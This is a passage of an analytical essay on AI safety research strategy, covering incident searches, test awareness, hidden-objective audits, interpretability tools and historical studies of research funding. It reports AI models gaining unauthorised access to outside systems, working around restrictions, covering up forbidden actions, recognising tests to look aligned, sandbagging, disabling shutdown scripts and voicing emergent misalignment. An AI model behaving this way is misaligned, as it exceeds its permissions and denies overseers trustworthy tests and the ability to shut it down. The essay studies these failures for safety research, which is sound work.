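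The tip would have startled almost anybody who read it in July, and it went unnoticed only because nobody did. More reading would help, but there is far too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

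Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute without a break would need more than 900 years. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but such a search finds only what people thought to look for. Reading transcripts at random avoids that problem but is inefficient when faults are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a fault, someone who reads 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

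Once developers start looking, they also have to avoid getting used to what they find. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviours it disclosed in October as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had done minimal harm. A developer that saw hundreds of harmless workarounds could come to treat them the way NASA treated erosion. Anthropic had not done so by October, when it was changing its training and had turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

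### When a clean record looks too clean

The main reply in defence of premise 4 is that concealment often leaves its own trace. The financier Bernard Madoff paid his clients with money from newer clients and reported invented trading profits to them, but those profits were too smooth. In 2005 an analyst named Harry Markopolos told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that a fund investing with Madoff had reported losses in only 7 of 174 months. The stock market falls in about a third of months. Even a strategy that lost money in only 10% of months, independently, would have about a 0.3% chance of having so few losing months.

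But few people reacted as Markopolos did. His employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, so he tried to work out how it could produce such results and concluded that it couldn't. Many investors found the same smooth returns reassuring. Markopolos first warned the Commission in 2000, but it never uncovered the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when clients were asking for more money than he had.

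A similar trace appeared in Anthropic's 2025 misalignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model was also much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference as the model ran. This partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

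The surprising score was useful because it had more than one explanation. Suppose the developers had thought there was an 80% chance that the new model would score about as badly as earlier ones, a 10% chance that training had fixed the problem, and a 10% chance that the model would recognize that it was being tested. A score of 0% would make it equally likely that the model had improved or that the tests no longer worked. The developers could then check which it was, as Anthropic did.

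At least some of the improvement appears to be real, since the model also improved in situations where it had no way of knowing that it was in a test, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Suppressing part of a network's activity can also change its behaviour in other ways, so some of the 8% may be a side effect. The result doesn't prove that the model was hiding a goal, because training may simply have taught it to behave well in situations that look like tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representation of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Still, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

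Observers can expect traces like these when they have a good idea of what an honest record looks like. Markopolos knew how often share prices fall, and Anthropic had scores from earlier models. Traces are also more likely when observers have a second source of information, such as emissions measured on the road, that is outside the control of whoever is hiding the fault. Both conditions are harder to meet with a new kind of AI system, because nobody has yet seen enough of its normal behaviour to recognise an abnormal record.

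A warning sign can also stop being surprising. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often recognised that they were tests, according to a passage of its report that Willison quoted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Sonnet 5, mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity could largely be used to tell tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour and said it would watch the trend. Signs of test awareness no longer surprise anyone, so developers now have to check for its effects routinely.

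Nobody can say how often concealment leaves a trace, because the only known cases are those in which somebody noticed one. A list of exposed frauds, such as Volkswagen's and Madoff's, leaves out frauds that were never discovered, so it makes concealment look harder than it is.

### Searching for a fault that may not exist

One way to get better evidence is to plant a fault and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that it might have a hidden objective but not what that objective was. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three teams found the objective. Those three could examine the network and its training data, while the fourth could only send the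 model messages and read its replies.

This is encouraging because it shows that people can find a concealed objective if they have enough access. But the teams started looking because the organisers told them there might be something to find, not because something had surprised them.

Four teams are also too few to show how reliable such audits are. If an audit catches 75% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 5% to 1.3%. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of only about 20%, and at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only from 5% to 4%. *AuditBench* also cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could study models only from the outside failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

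Real auditors may also search less carefully than the teams did, because most of the systems they examine will probably be sound. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The best protection may be to plant faults regularly, so that auditors keep finding some.

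Judging a real AI model is harder still, since nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claimed that the models it covered were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervaded their behaviour without anyone knowing. It based this partly on the company's experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests. Such evidence depends on the developer's ability to notice faults. If the earlier models had failures that nobody discovered, experience with them would look just as reassuring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when companies report good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether their training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

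METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had already questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests in a March review. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

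The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a sounder reason than a clean record, because a system that can't do much harm is safe even if it has a hidden fault. But this reason will stop applying as models become more capable, and developers will then depend much more on their ability to find hidden faults.

### A threat argued for in advance

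An argument can give researchers a reason to look for dangerous failures even when nothing surprising has happened. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained system might acquire a goal of its own and behave well during training so that it could pursue that goal later. No known system had done this, but the argument gave researchers a reason to build models with hidden objectives, practise finding those objectives, and ask whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

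An argument can also make up for some of curiosity's weaknesses. It can interest people in a danger that has never occurred and help them recognise its first signs, much as Bruner and Postman's students spotted trick cards sooner once they knew such cards existed. A developer who has read that models might recognise when they are being tested is more likely to be suspicious of a score of 0%.

Anyone can argue for a hidden danger, and a clean record never quite disproves one, so someone could keep researchers searching forever. To prevent this, whoever proposes a threat should explain why routine tests would miss it, which other test could catch it, and how many clean results would be enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault, and each of five independent tests would catch it 60% of the time. Five clean results would lower the chance to about 0.05%. The researchers could then stop, unless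 the harm would be so great that even this risk was too high. A threat does not have to be likely to justify the search, because finding a hidden fault can matter a great deal when it would change a decision to release a system.

In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that weakened pollution controls on the highway but let the engines pass the official test. Carmakers had a similar motive and similar technology, and road tests could have caught any that cheated. Regulators therefore had good reason to test diesel cars on the road, without waiting for a surprising result, ten years before Volkswagen began selling diesels that cheated the test.

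## What curiosity found and missed in interpretability

Premise 5 of the argument for following curiosity is that filling the gaps in understanding it leads to will help make AI safe. Interpretability is a good field for testing this, because many of its researchers have worked on whatever puzzled them and expected safety to benefit later. The field grew from a handful of people in 2020 to hundreds in 2025, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. We can now ask what some of its best-known projects did for safety.

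### Breaking a network into readable parts

A language model turns each word or part of a word it reads into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recounts that early researchers tried to understand networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model learns more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of 3,600 dimensions, at most 3,600 directions can be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent each concept with its own direction, and the concepts will rarely interfere if only a few are active at once.

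A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the activations x and computes a strength for each of many components, replacing any negative strength with zero. It then uses the strengths z to build a copy of the activations, x̂:

z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, b and c to make the following total as small as possible:

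loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active components)

The first term grows when the copy is poor, the second grows when the autoencoder uses many components, and λ sets the balance between them. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model had about 131,000 components, of which about 114 were active at a time. A sentence about fog on the Golden Gate Bridge might activate a "bridge" component strongly, a "San Francisco" component less strongly and a "weather" component slightly. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they work out what a component means afterwards from the text that activates it most.

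Sparse autoencoders appealed to curious people because they seemed to offer a list of the concepts inside a model, including ones nobody had thought of, and because each component was a small puzzle. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders its main work, aiming to use them on larger models and study how they behave.

In December 2025 the team judged in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. It had mostly tried to copy a model's activations more accurately with fewer active components, but nobody knew what a somewhat better copy was good for, or how good a copy had to be before anyone could rely on it. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that made the method popular, it had learned little about whether the method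 would lead to readable models.

Curiosity is only partly to blame for this. The team had a strategic reason to want readable activations. It measured its progress carefully, but by the quality of the tool rather than by what the tool could do.

### Testing the tool on real tasks

The team learned more when it applied sparse autoencoders to a practical task. In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that they had tried to use them to detect users who want help with something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers expected a probe built from a few autoencoder components to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would rely on the few relevant concepts rather than on accidental patterns in the training data.

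They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer a harmful request). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. Probes that used a single component could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 components fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An ordinary probe also scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activations, so the copy had left out something relevant.

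*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Sparse probes beat the best ordinary method on 2.2% of them, so the earlier result on one task was probably not just due to a bad choice of task. Sparse probes did no better when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage.

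One component responded to mentions of living rooms and scored 0.99 at picking out English sentences that contained the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the component did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had seen only the English examples would have had no reason to doubt that it represented the idea of a living room.

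Kantamneni and colleagues also nearly misled themselves. Sparse probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time when the sparse probes could use every word of the prompt and the ordinary probes used only the last. This fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, so the apparent success had come mostly from a weak baseline.

The results on unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, were mixed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried it on two small Gemma models, using biology questions from a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They looked for components that were often active on dangerous biology and rarely on harmless biology. Switching these off didn't work, but forcing them to negative values did. Changing a single component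 this way could make a model fail some of the questions with few side effects, but changing several at once caused side effects at least as large as those of the existing method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified version keeps more of the harmless knowledge than the earlier approaches.

A good score on such a test may still mislead a developer. Nanda told Wiblin that the field of unlearning should call itself knowledge suppression, because the knowledge is usually still in the model and someone with full control of the model can often bring it back. He compared this with a well-known study in which David Bau's group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave train directions to Rome. Later work showed that it could also say Barack Obama was born in Rome if the question mentioned the Eiffel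 Tower first. The edit had overridden the old fact without removing it. The researchers had learned something real about how models recall facts, but a developer who used the same idea to delete knowledge of bioweapons could be dangerously overconfident.

Sam Marks, who led the hidden-objective experiment described earlier, did not accept that the probe results settled whether sparse autoencoders were useful. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to expect this. Nanda replied that probes were only one part of the evidence. Sparse autoencoders had also done badly on several other tasks, their components had many known flaws, and if the tool were as good as people had hoped, it "really should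 not be this hard to find good use cases".

Both points seem right. A failed probe can't show that a list of concepts is wrong. But researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders as a route to safety, and by 2025 they had few examples of safety tasks where the method clearly beat a simpler one.

### Finding things nobody had asked about

Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers had no particular question, as with entity recognition. In 2024 Javier Ferrando, Nanda and colleagues looked for components that separated well-known people, films, songs and cities from ones a model had no facts about, and found both "known" and "unknown" components. Amplifying an "unknown" component made the model decline to answer questions about famous people, while amplifying a "known" one made it more likely to invent facts about people who did not exist.

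The finding matters for safety because a model that confidently makes things up can do harm. It was also a real discovery, since the search for the components didn't use any information about whether the model declined to answer. Yet the DeepMind team thinks the work mattered mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find something unexpected, and less for what it revealed about invented facts.

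A smaller success came out of the failed experiment on harmful prompts. One of the best components for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before running the main comparison. This probably helped the ordinary probe too, and it makes the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders.

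Researchers can often make the same discoveries with simpler methods, though. Kantamneni and colleagues used a component to discover that a standard grammar dataset had many wrong labels, then found that an ordinary probe exposed them too. Sparse autoencoders helped a team find the planted goal in the hidden-objective experiment, but Marks points out that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. A discovery still counts if a simple tool would have led to it, but it is weaker evidence that the elaborate tool was worth building.

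The reason for building it has also come into question. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to studying single neurons in a modern language model. They found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The strong activations that remained usually had one or a few main roles. Given a short written description of a neuron, another AI model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

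If this holds up, the belief that neurons are unreadable was partly a mistaken certainty, and it sent much of the field on a detour. The belief was reasonable at the time, because Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run the experiments and write the descriptions, which nobody could have done in 2023. They also agree that some neurons do respond to unrelated things. Still, few researchers stayed curious about neurons once the confusing ones had led them to look for new ways to take a network apart.

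### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

In 2025 DeepMind's team investigated a result that had alarmed many people. Researchers had given AI models a series of maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, which was on the same computer, in some cases even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". This looked like the desire for self-preservation that safety researchers had long warned about.

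Nanda wanted to investigate because he thought the behaviour might be real, though his manager thought the project was boring. The team's best tools for studying a model's internals were expensive to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Senthooran Rajamanoharan began by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Gemini had written that it could not finish the problems if the computer shut down. Sometimes it also wrote that dealing with the script might be the real test.

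This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and was guessing which one mattered more. The team tested the idea by changing the prompt. When they told Gemini that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it always complied, even when they added that the developers would wipe the machine and replace the model with a better one. The project ended there, with no need for any of the specialised tools.

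The answer was useful because Nanda wants his team to be able to tell decision-makers when a frightening demonstration is harmless, so that they will listen when one isn't. Nanda's suspicion was wrong, but his curiosity led him to a question whose answer could change what people do. His manager was bored by the question and would not have pursued it.

The same team admits to "a strong bias" among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. This bias differs from curiosity about a question. Someone who wants to know why Gemini disables a script will accept any method that gives the answer, while someone who enjoys taking networks apart will want a question that requires it and may overlook an explanation the model has already written in English. In the shutdown study, the team avoided this mistake partly because the elaborate tools required too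 many resources, so the study shows that a simple method can be enough, but not that the researchers had overcome their bias. The same preference may explain some of the effort that went into sparse autoencoders, which did no better than a simple subtraction of activations when Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough. Nanda himself worked on a study in which models were asked whether magnesium has a bigger atomic number than aluminium, and then whether aluminium has a bigger one than magnesium. Some said yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. In later tests by Palisade Research, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better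 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more of its thinking a model leaves unwritten, the more developers will need tools for examining its internals, and some of those tools will come from people who were drawn to elaborate methods before anyone needed them.

### Two accidental discoveries

Emergent misalignment is the best recent case for following surprise. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the finding that training on a narrow dataset can make a model misaligned in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training, and published it in February 2025. They looked further because one of their models, which had learned to write insecure code, gave strange answers to questions about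 itself.

"Emergent Misalignment" trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which it gave users code with security holes and did not mention them. It then tested the model on ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that humans should be enslaved by AI. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions, chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect almost disappeared. So the insecure code alone was not the cause, and what it implied about the model's intentions seems to have mattered.

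Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones very surprising. Judging a result on a list is also easier than thinking of the experiment, so someone planning research from a list of known dangers probably would not have run this experiment soon.

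Because of this discovery, developers now know that a small amount of narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to study affected models and found a component, linked to morally dubious characters in fiction and elsewhere, that strongly controlled the effect. They also found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. This is one of the clearest cases in which sparse autoencoders helped with a safety problem by revealing something researchers had not specified in advance.

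Grokking was an earlier accidental discovery, and it has been less useful to safety research. Around 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI were training small networks on tables of arithmetic. By one account, a researcher went on holiday and left the training running. After about a thousand steps, a network could answer every training example but failed on new ones, so it seemed only to have memorised the examples. After close to a million steps, it began to get the new ones right.

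This fascinated many people, among them Nanda, who in 2023 worked out with colleagues what one such network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. A person would add and then subtract 113. The network instead treated the numbers as positions on a circle. For a few whole numbers k, with w = 2πk/113, it computed waves from each input and combined them with an identity from school trigonometry:

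cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then scored each answer n by adding up cos(w(a + b − n)) over the different values of k. The right answer gets the highest possible total because a + b − n is a multiple of 113, which makes every cosine equal 1. For a wrong answer, at least some cosines are lower. Sharkey and colleagues use this as an example of a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

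Nanda and colleagues also found that the circular method had been developing inside the network well before its answers improved. If dangerous abilities also build up gradually before they appear, developers could detect them in advance. But the researchers could measure the build-up only because they already knew what the network was going to learn, and nobody knows this about a large model's future abilities. Sharkey and colleagues still list predicting such abilities as an open problem in the field.

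So far, grokking has mostly given safety research a hopeful idea, an unusually complete example of a network that people understand, and some researchers who were drawn in by the puzzle and stayed to work on safety. Grokking differs from emergent misalignment largely in where the surprise happened. Betley and colleagues were asking a model that millions of people used about its own behaviour, so almost anything strange they saw would have had some bearing on safety. A strange result in a network that can only add is much harder to connect to safety.

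### Exploring first and testing last

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five members in late 2025, comes closest to letting curiosity guide its research on models that matter. According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, the team picks an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 began this way. Nanda's team calls Lindsey's team unusually successful but doubts that many others could work with so few restraints.

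Lindsey's team starts from behaviour in models that Anthropic is about to release or already uses. A question about such a model is likely to matter to somebody's decision even before anyone knows the answer. This starting point leaves the team much less free to choose what it investigates than how.

In December 2026 Lindsey described a further move in this direction at Anthropic, where interpretability researchers had for years aimed mainly to understand networks completely by breaking them into readable parts. Over the past year they had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted actions to their causes. They still did some basic research on how models think and generalise. They made this change partly because Claude models had by then attacked real computer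 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people needed to know why.

The two best-known teams in the field both set out to understand networks for its own sake, with safety as a distant goal, and both have since moved toward work more directly tied to safety. This fits poorly with the strong form of premise 5. It fits the weak form better, because the teams are using skills and tools they developed in the earlier period. Nanda has said that his own expectations moved from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one.

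Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, defends the older way of working. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that he wants the field to continue in the "creative, chaotic way" it always has, with careful theory alongside wild experiments. As an example of the practical gains, he points to researchers who found out how language models copy earlier patterns in a text and used this to design better networks.

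But this shows that curiosity can make AI more capable, whereas premise 5 requires that it make AI safer. Potts concedes a lot about safety. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found the cause by looking inside the network. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely first on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. The Sonnet 4.5 tests, published the following month, were the kind of success story he had lacked.

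Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is much harsher. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised a "genius worship culture" around Olah. His criticism has some credibility because he left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021, long before the results came in. He objects more to imitation than to curiosity. If hundreds of people entered the field because a few admired researchers found it fascinating, its popularity was weak evidence that the work mattered. However, his forecast fits the ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks better than it fits the field's more modest work, some of which has since helped to test and investigate real models.

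### Missing failures and missing comparisons

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often curiosity leads to a finding, because people mostly hear about projects that found something. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had reported sparse autoencoders failing to help on a practical task, although dozens of papers had covered how to improve them. Some teams now publish informal notes to make up for this. DeepMind's include negative results, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) contributed in October to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which carry small findings that the team is unlikely to turn into a paper. But a researcher who spends three months on a puzzle and learns nothing has little to report, even in an informal note.

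The number of people following their curiosity also matters. Nanda's team suspects that most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven basic science. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects began from curiosity and 5% of them helped with safety, while the other 100 began from a safety problem and 10% of them helped. The first group would have produced 45 successes and the second 10. More than four in five successes would have come from curiosity, even though a project that began from a safety problem was twice as likely to help.

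Even a complete record of failures wouldn't show what the same people could have done instead. Someone running routine tests might have found emergent misalignment a few months later. The researchers who spent 2024 on sparse autoencoders might have found something more important by reading transcripts of models behaving oddly, or they might have found nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues could compare two kinds of probe because they ran both on the same 113 datasets. Nobody has compared following curiosity with working back from a danger in this way, by assigning half of a group of similar researchers to each approach and giving them all the same models and the same year.

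## Whether the history of science favours curiosity

Interpretability is a young field, and a discovery made there in 2023 may still prove useful in 2040. People who defend curiosity therefore often cite older sciences, where there have been decades or centuries to see which results became useful.

### Galileo and the glassmakers

Bau based *In Defense of Curiosity* on a talk he gave to interpretability researchers in December 2025, in reply to the pragmatic vision of Nanda's team. He compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which had the practical benefit of letting people read and work for years longer. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next June, built his own within days and soon improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed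 the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary.

Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau writes that there was no practical reason to look there and that "Galileo was just curious." Bau thinks people are at a similar moment now, because AI gives them a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use. But he doesn't want this to replace practical work, and he thinks the most important research is a third kind, which helps people learn from AI.

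A reader named Davi objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious. Galileo had long been interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and hoped the telescope would help settle the question. Bau agreed the next day and added some of this background to the essay. He wrote that "some questions are more important than others" and that he wasn't recommending "idle random musings".

This concession changes what the example supports, because Galileo had a new instrument and a famous open question it could help answer, so he didn't need curiosity to tell him where the gap was. Another reader suggested that Galileo was curious because he could at last expect a definite answer, which fits the experiments in which people preferred tasks they were getting better at. Thomas Harriot also drew the Moon through a telescope, in England in the summer of 1609, a few months before Galileo did.

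Comroe and Dripps, in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), called stories like this "for instances". They told several themselves, including one about Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays while studying a problem in physics, not looking for a way to see inside patients. But they thought these stories would not convince the editor of a scientific journal and should not decide a country's science policy. Two groups had already looked for better evidence by tracing inventions back to the research behind them, and had reached opposite conclusions.

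### Twenty weapons and five inventions

The US Department of Defense carried out the first of these studies, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), in the 1960s. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a navigation satellite, looking for science and technology that an earlier system of the same kind had not used. They traced each new idea to whoever had thought of it by asking its users where they had got it, then asking each source the same question. They found 710 of these contributions, which they called events, and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

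In 61% of the events, the researchers were working towards a particular system. Sherwin, who oversaw the project, reported in 1966 that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events and that only 0.3% came from undirected science. That would be about two of the 710.

The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds research without a practical mission, commissioned the 1968 study "Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science" (TRACES). It covered five inventions: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials used in computer memory, and a method for trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas. About 70% of the events behind them came from research with no practical mission, most often 20 to 30 years before the invention.

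Much of this disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. TRACES went back to the 1850s, while Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War. The Polaris missile entered service in 1960, so Hindsight would have left out any research that took more than about 15 years to reach it. Yet Hindsight itself found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, whereas basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years.

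The table shows how much the time limit alone can matter. It assumes that an invention depends on two pieces of research from each of the previous 100 years, and that the research from the last 20 years was directed and the older research was undirected.

| Years traced back | Directed | Undirected | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
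| 100 | 40 | 160 | 80% |

All four rows describe the same invention, the video recorder. Looking further back isn't automatically fairer, because the undirected share keeps rising and there is no obvious place to stop. A study could go back far enough to count the first observation of magnetism as a contribution.

Hindsight also left out whatever old and new weapons had in common. Sherwin and Isenson report in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that only 10% of the innovations behind the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones, 10 to 20 years earlier. Comparing the systems this way is a sensible way to find out what recent research added, but it gives no credit to Newton's laws, which both generations of missile needed. The study also counted the transistor's invention as one event, the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo. Sherwin wrote that the results did not call into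 question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

The more useful finding for safety researchers is that the science behind the most weapons was mostly independent of any particular weapon, but was guided by people who knew in detail what problems the design engineers faced. This science was information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works similarly when it chooses its own puzzles to study in models that the company is about to release.

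Hindsight also looked at important scientific contributions by researchers who were not recognised experts. In a sample of these cases, other scientists had strongly disagreed with the approach, and the researchers had to break away and find new funding. The Department concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. This supports letting some people follow hunches that their colleagues reject, though the study could not count the rejected hunches that failed.

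### The research behind heart surgery

Comroe and Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons development applied to medicine. To avoid picking advances that would favour basic research, they asked about 40 physicians to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on them. Almost all the voters put open-heart surgery first.

Comroe and Dripps then asked what people had needed to learn before each advance could happen. Open-heart surgery needs a machine to pump and oxygenate the patient's blood, and the machine is useless if the blood clots. The surgeon John Gibbon began working on one in 1934, the year that pure heparin, which prevents clotting, became available. Researchers had discovered heparin while studying how blood clots. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps listed 137 such bodies of knowledge and chose 529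 key articles behind them. They reported in 1976 that 41% of the articles had no clinical aim when they were written, and that 62% described basic research.

These two figures differ because Comroe and Dripps defined basic research as any attempt to find the mechanism behind an effect. By this definition, a doctor who studied how a drug lowers blood pressure in order to treat patients was doing basic research. Hindsight would have called that work directed because it started from a practical problem, so the 41% is more comparable to Hindsight's 0.3%. The gap is still enormous, but Comroe and Dripps also set no limit on how far back they looked, and traced the electrocardiogram to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

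The share of articles without a clinical aim also varied between advances. It was 56% for the treatment of high blood pressure but only 16% for the prevention of polio, although that was 3 articles out of 19.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study, this time on the intensive care of newborn babies. They gave up because they couldn't find a consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women at risk of early labour helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became routine only after researchers combined the results of many trials. On a strict reading, the statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, as was whatever led to it.

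Grant and colleagues instead started from recent papers on five advances, took the 5% of references that these papers cited most, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. They called a paper basic if it appeared in a journal that mainly publishes basic research. They reported that only 2% to 21% of the papers in the oldest generation, which was typically about 17 years older than the newest, were basic.

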